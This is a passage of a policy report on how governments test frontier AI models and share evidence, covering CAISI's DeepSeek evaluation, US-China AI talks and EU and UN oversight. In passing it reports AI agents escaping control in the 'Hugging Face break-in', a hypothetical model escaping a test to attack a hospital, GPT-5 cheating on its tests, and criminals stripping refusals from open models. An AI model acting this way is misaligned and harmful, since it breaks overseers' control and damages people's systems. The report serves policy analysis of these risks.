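CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in selling American technology. It evaluated DeepSeek's models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which orders federal agencies to examine foreign AI systems. When the evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that relying on DeepSeek's models was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Readers in other countries could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that embarrassed American companies.

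CAISI's choice of questions is easier to criticise than the answers it got. Deciding which statements count as misleading party narratives takes judgement, and CAISI doesn't seem to have run a matching test of American models on American official narratives. The download figures measure DeepSeek's popularity, which is a fair concern for the Commerce Department but isn't a property of the model. Presenting these findings alongside the jailbreak rate makes the report look more like a case against a competitor than it needed to.

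The evidence of bias in CAISI's capability results is weak. Its table shows V4 Pro level with or ahead of Opus 4.6 on science problems and mathematics, a result that a propagandist would be unlikely to publish. The institute has also published evidence that an American model, GPT-5, cheated on its tests. DeepSeek's parameters are public, so DeepSeek or anyone else can rerun the public benchmarks and dispute the numbers. They can't rerun private tests such as PortBench, which are the best protection against contamination, so a Chinese reader has to take those results on trust.

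A second government's involvement helps with that. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was far behind them but ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it helping with attacks. Britain competes less directly with China in AI than the United States does, but it is a close American ally. A test run by Singapore or Kenya using the network's agreed methods would probably persuade more people.

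### How many months behind

CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

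The two institutes could both be right, because CAISI combined five fields into one measure while the British institute looked only at cyber tasks. The estimated lag also depends on which older model a tester treats as equal to the new one. Companies release new models only every few months, so choosing a different model can change the estimate by months. Officials who quote "the gap" with China should at least say which ability they mean.

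The main news in the British figure was that the gap had narrowed. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, one of the institute's senior officials, spoke in June of perhaps five to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that the institute warned that defenders would have less time to prepare.

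Open models can trail the best models by fewer months than before and still be as far behind in ability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an open model six to ten months behind can complete tasks about a quarter to two-fifths as long. If the doubling time has fallen to around three months, as the British data suggested earlier this year, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a fifth to two-fifths as long, so the gap in ability would be as large as before, or larger. The lag in months still matters to defenders, because a power company that needs six months to replace its old software is worse off with five months' warning than with eight, whatever the gap in ability.

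### What Shanghai found

Chinese researchers have also published tests for severe dangers. The most extensive are in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers: cyber-attack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each, it used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should suspend development or release.

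No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber-attack or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were above it, and said they would need more detailed work to say more.

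These findings were similar to those of Western testers at the time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, it also could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, and the later British experiments confirmed that models are highly persuasive. The laboratory also tested for collusion, which most official lists did not yet include, a year before OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board.

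However, the agreement is about the models of mid-2025. All the reassuring results on hacking predate Claude Mythos Preview, and the best American models have since gone well beyond the abilities that the laboratory tested. The lists of dangers are more likely to still apply. Researchers in Shanghai and London chose mostly the same things to test without a joint exercise, which is fairly good evidence that experts in both countries worry about the same abilities.

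### If the strongest Chinese models become closed

The institutes have learned from joint exercises why their numbers differ, but the largest exercise did not name the models and left China out. CAISI's tests produce scores for named Chinese models within weeks of release, but the models' developers have no say in the methods. CAISI's access also depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' parameters, a commercial decision they could reverse at any time.

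If Moonshot sold access to its next model only through its own servers, CAISI could still open an account and test it. But CAISI would be testing the model behind whatever filters the company had added, and the score could be far below what Moonshot's own staff or a Chinese government agency could get. Moonshot could also change the model between tests, or close the account if it recognised the customer. Its engineers would see CAISI's private tasks and could train the next version on them.

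Chinese testers are already in this position with the strongest American models, which are closed. They can test an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss as thoroughly as they like, but they can test the closed models only as far as the companies allow, and Anthropic keeps its strongest models from China altogether.

Europe might retain some access. The EU's AI Act covers developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A Chinese company that wanted European customers would therefore have to answer questions from EU regulators that it could ignore if they came from the US government. It could also choose not to sell in Europe to avoid these obligations.

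A closed Chinese model would be less dangerous in one respect, because criminals couldn't download it and remove its refusals. The British estimate of four to seven months would then be less useful as a warning about who might soon have these abilities. But governments outside China would know less about the models the Chinese state could use. Neither side would be able to test the other's best models properly, so tests run jointly by rivals would be almost the only way left to learn what those models can do.

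## The United States and China: the talks of 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have apparently never tested an AI model together, but they have discussed AI on and off since May 2024. In November 2026, a senior American official said he expected them to compare ways of testing models before release. The talks are hard to follow because the two sides rarely publish the same account of them. If both governments put something in writing, they very probably agreed on it, but a remark in a television interview shows only how one side wanted to describe the meeting.

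| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | both: an exchange of views on AI risks | participants: Chinese officials called runaway AI an academic worry |
| Lima, November 2024 | both: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US: a foundation for more work on AI safety |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | US: the talks will aim to keep models from non-state actors |
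| Washington, September 2026 | both: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: AI should remain under human control | US: humans will take part in military decisions, and there will be "joint guardrails" |

### Why the Geneva meeting failed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar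 account, saying the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to the export controls.

The official lists of participants make the contrast look less sharp. China's delegation included its science ministry, its industry ministry and its internet regulator. The two leading Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, were technology policy officials. But Geopolitechs' (2024) translation of the Chinese statement shows that China's co-chair was Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of relations with North America and Oceania. In a later piece, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Geopolitechs argued that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing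 risks.

The governments published no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression". Neither government reported that anyone had called loss of control an academic worry, so that claim depends on what participants remembered two years later.

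Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought that misalignment seemed abstract to them, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in the most advanced systems or so unaware of their dangers. He thinks China hadn't chosen to be behind. If Remler is right, the delegation may have understood the danger but cared more about chips.

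### The agreement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, six months after the Geneva talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people often describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. An AI system could still search satellite data for signs of a missile launch and raise the alarm. A president with ten minutes to respond would then control the decision, but might have little besides that alarm to base it on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to AI Safety China's *China-US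 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on anything in this area, and he thought they had to start with a basic principle. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that each side would have kept humans in charge without the agreement. The two governments had negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement was therefore easy to agree on, but it probably changed very little. It also gave testers nothing to assess, because the rule applies regardless of how capable a model is.

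### Beijing: a dialogue without a published agenda

Official talks on AI then stopped. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue them, but that it didn't seem particularly interested. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change of mind in spring 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, which alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Chinese institutions had no access to it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

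Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He didn't say what it would cover. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue by then, though it had already published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit.

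The American account came from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. China had announced a dialogue without saying what it would cover, and no joint text included the subject Bessent named.

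Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they took four months to start. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists events in the meantime that can't have helped relations. American officials debated whether Chinese companies had copied US models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the US of double standards and "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

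### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

In early September, two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that a dialogue devoted entirely to AI would take place in the middle of the month (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The US Treasury said only that the sides "may meet in October". On September 20, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence on AI, which adds nothing to the headline. The planned AI session seems to have become one item in a day of trade talks.

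Xi went to Washington later that week, and this time both governments published an agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. Both provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both refer to the "next exchange", so the governments probably count New York as the first. The White House wrote that the next one would be "by" November, while China wrote "in" November.

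The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and under that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover any existing system. Trump, however, uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The White House said that both sides had agreed to his term, but China didn't use it in its announcement.

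Neither government has explained which incidents would justify a call, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each would have to tell the other. Suppose agents running on the imaginary model Larch escape from a test in California and break into a hospital's servers in Wuhan. The hospital's staff see an intrusion from American addresses. If Chinese officials use the channel to ask whether this is an attack, the Americans can reassure them only if Larch's developer has noticed the escape and told the government. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, and until then an American official could honestly have said only that the government didn't know.

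Such a call could still give both sides a reason to investigate before retaliating. Xiao warns that governments under pressure may have little time to distinguish a technical failure from a deliberate attack. She suggests beginning with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a modest step that would at least establish who answers the call.

The two countries also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their defence officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. This was the fourth meeting of their working group, and nothing in the Chinese account of it concerns AI.

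### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent gave the clearest description of the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but that the US should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also mentioned an agreement to set up the incident channel. He apparently didn't say that the channel was working, although more than six weeks had passed since the summit.

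This was an American official's public statement of what he hoped to do, and China doesn't seem to have published a matching commitment to discuss pre-release tests. Still, the statement went further than the Washington texts, which mention only "risks and benefits", a description that would fit a day of talks on jobs and education alone.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech portal Centrum.cz observed that a similar account published by China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

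The next day Bessent told CNBC about a much more specific understanding on military decisions. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement after the talks mentioned it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. Nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike, a question Centrum.cz also raised.

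Trump said in the White House briefing room on the same day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". This was a change of tone from May, when he had said that guardrails between competitors didn't really work. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. So far, "joint guardrails" describes an intention, and it may turn out to mean the dialogue that already exists.

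It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November has taken place as a separate session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as that exchange. If they do, the dialogue has not yet brought testers together.

The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. About two weeks before the summit, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported that Trump had told Fox News Xi planned to come. The presidents also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, which will leave less time for AI. But the formal agenda may leave them plenty of room. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the US had removed much of the substance from the G20's programme and saw the event largely as a setting for the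 two leaders to meet.

### What each side has raised

According to Chen, the US had three main items on its list for September. It wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyber-attacks, and proposed that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent them. It was worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking skill of Mythos. It also wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model on them. Bessent had raised a fourth concern, about non-state actors, in May.

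Distillation belongs on this list because it can pass on a capability without the safeguards, although it isn't a dangerous capability in itself and companies often do it with their own models. In an April memo, the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial scale" and said that the process deliberately removed security protocols. The Los Angeles Times noted that the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. The worries about copying and non-state actors are connected, because a criminal group could download the resulting model if a Chinese company published it.

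The most direct remedy would be for China to stop its companies from publishing strong open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the US not to ask for this. China would see the request as an attempt to use safety talks to weaken its companies, and the US encourages its own open models and places no such restriction on them. But as long as both countries allow their companies to publish strong open-weight models, they can do little to keep non-state actors from getting them. Bessent's stated aim therefore conflicts with both governments' policies.

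China's main concerns are loss of control and whether the US regulates its own companies enough. Shortly before the September talks, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". According to Chen, a blog affiliated with state media added that any limits on the strongest models should apply equally to Chinese and American ones. Scott Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about American regulation. That concern is understandable, since the reviews under the American executive order of June are voluntary and the government hasn't released its criteria. Xiao complains that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda. This makes its priorities harder to establish than Washington's, and the concerns listed here are partly reconstructed from warnings and second-hand reports.

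At Geneva, Americans raised the risk of runaway AI, which the Chinese reportedly found academic. By 2026 these positions had partly reversed, with the reported American agenda mostly about hacking and theft, and China warning about loss of control. China's new framework shows that its interest in loss of control isn't just tactical, but the subject has also become convenient for Beijing because the best-known incidents involved American models. The Hugging Face break-in would fit either agenda because it was a cyber-attack by AI agents that their developer had failed to control. The two governments could probably discuss it without first agreeing on which danger matters more.

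The agenda that Reuters reported does not include biological weapons, though Xiao, MacCarthy and Schonander all name them as a suitable subject. Bessent may have had such weapons in mind when he spoke of non-state actors. It would be odd for the governments to leave them out for long, since an epidemic would threaten both countries wherever it began.

### Whether to confine the talks to testing

Singer wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, which attack a model to find its faults before release. He would keep some things secret, including the methods each side uses to make models disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology fed into the models. He would also reject any trade of chips for safety commitments. He argues that both countries now take extreme risks seriously enough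 to test for them, and cites the evaluations by Shanghai AI Laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander go further and propose talks without negotiation, in which each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and then do whatever it thought best. The talks would exclude export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models. To avoid another Geneva, they want each delegation to include both senior officials and people who know the technology. Other experts are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and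 the theft of models.

The narrow approach could produce results fairly quickly. Suppose Chinese testers gave a model like Larch too few tokens and concluded that it couldn't take over a company network. An American could tell them how many tokens models had needed in the British tests. The Chinese testers would try again and might find a danger they had missed, without the American giving away any secrets. But that figure is already public, as are many of the methods that testers can safely share. The talks would add most where methods are unpublished, but governments usually have a reason for not publishing them.

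### Talks without verification

Opposition to such talks stems partly from earlier agreements with Beijing that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage, including the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks on cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China obtains easier terms by saying it is behind. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. People who believe this will think even a small delay is too risky.

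An unverified promise is a particular problem when breaking it brings an advantage, as it could with the understanding on military decisions. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. If American commanders waited for a person's approval and Chinese commanders didn't, the Americans would react more slowly, and they couldn't tell from the outside whether an officer or a program had ordered a Chinese strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

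This is a strong objection to relying on the military understanding, or on any guardrails that come out of Shenzhen, unless the governments find a way to check them. It is a weaker objection to exchanging testing methods without any promises. Even that exchange may teach a rival something valuable, because better elicitation brings out more of a model's ability. Detailed instructions for testing a model's hacking skill also show how to get more hacking out of it. Singer's limits on what to share would need to cover such instructions, and testers would have to decide case by case which ones to withhold.

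Critics might also worry that a government will go easy on its rival to keep the talks going. Xiao does propose that the countries avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But the US didn't hold back before the Shenzhen meeting. Three days beforehand, its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, and the presidents still met.

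### Safety as a cover for containment

Chinese experts have the opposite worry, that the US will use safety to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the US wrote alone. As quoted by AI Safety China, she also warns that AI security shouldn't become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange as security threats.

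American officials have given this suspicion some support. When Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC, he added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks. At least one of the main negotiators therefore sees keeping China behind as a safety measure. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask what American testers planned to do with their findings.

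But the US has also restricted its own companies' models on security grounds, and the June order on Anthropic's models shut out close allies as well as China. Some Americans who favour tighter chip controls, such as McGuire, want to keep them out of the safety talks. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation reportedly used a meeting about safety to argue about chips. Each side has reason to suspect the other of bringing a trade dispute into safety talks.

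The main dispute may be over whether a test result can be used to justify a trade restriction. If Moonshot helped American testers bring out the full hacking ability of its next model, and a high score led to sanctions, other Chinese companies would be unlikely to help. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the US should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. An American delegation could promise not to, but China would have trouble believing it, because CAISI, which tests the models, belongs to the same department that restricts chip exports.

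## What governments can share, and how a recipient could trust it

Governments that distrust each other could still exchange some evidence about dangerous capabilities, because some kinds reveal much less than others. For example, sharing a definition of a dangerous hacking ability reveals almost nothing, but sharing access to a model that has it lets the recipient use that ability. The table starts with the evidence that is easiest to share.

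| Evidence | What the recipient learns | What the sender risks | Where it already happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | which abilities worry the sender, and at what level | showing what it would tolerate | the EU code, China's framework |
| Test methods | how to get comparable scores | helping a rival get more out of its models | the institutes' network |
| Summary results | roughly what a named model can do | revealing a lead or a weakness | CAISI's and UK AISI's public reports |
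| Incident notices | what went wrong and who may be exposed | blame, and attention to unfixed flaws | reports to the EU; the US-China channel, on paper |
| Test tasks and transcripts | whether a score deserves belief | a guide to misuse, and spoiled tests | the joint exercises |
| Access to the model | whatever its own testers can find | theft or copying of the model | developers' agreements with CAISI and UK AISI |

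This ordering is only a rule of thumb, and American policy on hacking is an exception in the first row. The benchmark used to decide which models the June executive order covers is classified. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to a concern that public thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. An ally may therefore hear that the imaginary model Larch is "covered" without knowing whether it can write a good phishing email or take over a hospital's network. If the ally knew the threshold, it could work out from the same message which networks to worry about.

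A summary result is often all a defender needs. A Danish official who learns that Larch can take over small, weakly defended networks doesn't need to see the test tasks before telling hospitals to install their updates. But publishing results can be politically awkward. According to Asia Society, American officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public evaluation reports while agencies put the new order into effect. CAISI published results for two Chinese models in July, so the pause was either short or didn't cover foreign models.

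Incident notices are harder because a useful one has to go out before the sender fully understands what happened. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests "selective sharing". The United States and China would start with limited information about worrying incidents, including what is already public, then share more. The Hugging Face break-in would suit a first attempt, since OpenAI and METR have both published long accounts of it. A notice about a new incident could initially give only the time it began, the kind of system affected, the internet addresses the agents used, and whether anyone had stopped them.

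### What stops governments from sharing

Sharing the details of a finding is most dangerous in biology. Suppose the British institute finds that Larch gets beginners past the laboratory step where most of them used to fail. Kenya's health ministry would like to know which step, so that it could watch for suspicious purchases, but if that detail leaked, attackers would learn it too.

The institute could instead share a countermeasure, as American officials have done for nuclear risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society reports that the agency and the company also built programs, called classifiers, that flag dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, and that other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Those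 developers can protect their models without seeing the classified tests. But they have to take some of the method's merits on trust, and someone who probed a classifier for long enough could work out what it blocks.

Company secrets cause the most trouble before a launch. Suppose Larch's developer lets the British institute test the model in March and plans to release it in May. The institute finds that Larch can take over a company network, and Denmark asks whether any dangerous new model is on the way. An honest answer would tell Denmark that Larch exists and roughly how good it is, which competitors and investors would like to know. The institute has no legal powers, so if the answer leaked, the developer could refuse to let it test the next model. The institute could speak freely once Larch was released in May, but Denmark would have lost two months. Singer wants governments to work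 closely with developers so that they don't accidentally give away intellectual property in talks with a rival. That is sensible as long as officials make the final decision, because a company will be tempted to call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

Governments have a reason to withhold even useful warnings if sharing them would mean giving up a military advantage. Suppose the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, used Larch to find a flaw in a router that both American and Chinese power companies rely on. Warning Beijing would help protect the Chinese grid, but the agency would lose a way to break into it.

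Chinese officials have their own reasons for caution. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who supports AI talks because they show Washington where China is succeeding and failing. She described this as a way to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese tester who read that might hesitate to admit that a model had escaped from a test.

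Finally, a government can't pass on data it has no right to obtain. In May 2026, a month after the British institute had published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, the European Commission still had no hands-on access to the model. In CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber model. But he said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to talks about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specifics when a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access from falling into the wrong hands. A developer could reasonably want those specifics before giving access to a powerful hacking tool.

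### What the European Union can now demand

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps. Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and any other information it needs to check a developer's compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can then order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

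A company that ignores a request, misleads the Commission or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

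Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's more detailed account links the figure of 30 to the copyright requests instead. The Chinese companies may therefore have received questions only about their training data. If they also had to explain their safety tests, the Commission could obtain by law some of the information that the US government now has to work out by downloading Chinese models.

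If Larch's developer never tested it on industrial networks, requesting documents won't produce a score, and the Commission would have to run the test itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission declined to say which model versions were involved.

The Commission also can't freely share what it learns, because Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets. The article allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. These agreements will matter most after a serious incident. Companies must report such incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch, so the Commission may learn of the next escaped agent before the country whose servers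 it is attacking does. The Commission should negotiate the agreements before that happens.

### What two scientific panels can tell everyone else

Most governments have neither a testing institute nor the EU's powers. They depend largely on published science, which two international bodies review for them.

The older project, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the February 2026 edition. Participating governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations have representatives on an advisory panel. Under the project's rules, described on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) page, the writers should work towards consensus, explain where and why experts disagree, and note any remaining dissenting views. The latest edition appeared two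 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so governments that relied on it had no warning of that particular jump in hacking ability.

The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China, and don't represent their governments. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel seems to have issued two substantial documents so far: a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and, on September 21, a short brief on the Hugging Face break-in, published as an "advance unedited version". The panel says on its page for the *Preliminary Report* that the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

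The preliminary report was already partly out of date when it was published, for reasons the panel can't easily fix. Ressa said it included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026), so the panel couldn't use a result until scientists had published it and others had accepted it. The panel is also limited by what companies disclose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that government experts mostly get the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law.

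If the doubling times cited in the report hold, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete would grow three- to eightfold in the year between two annual reports. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, including chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

The brief shows that the panel can work faster when companies disclose more. It came out 26 days after OpenAI and METR published their accounts. The numbers of agents and messages quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* were already public, so the brief mainly added the panel's judgement. The panel said in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping the incident was no assurance that people could reliably control today's AI agents. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat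 the uncertainty as evidence that these systems would stay controllable. A government with no experts of its own could get an interpretation that didn't come from the company responsible.

Critics question how independent the panel is. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on their evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. They also found no clear method for resolving disagreements and no declarations of members' interests. The missing declarations matter because one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and their remedies are fairly simple. The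 panel could publish members' interests and print their disagreements, as the International AI Safety Report's rules already allow. Bengio helps to lead both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

One advantage of the UN panel over private exchanges is that, according to the United Nations, every member state gets its assessments at the same time. Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. If they brought unpublished test results, its assessments would be more up to date, but 193 governments would have to trust findings they couldn't check.

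### What rivals could exchange in private

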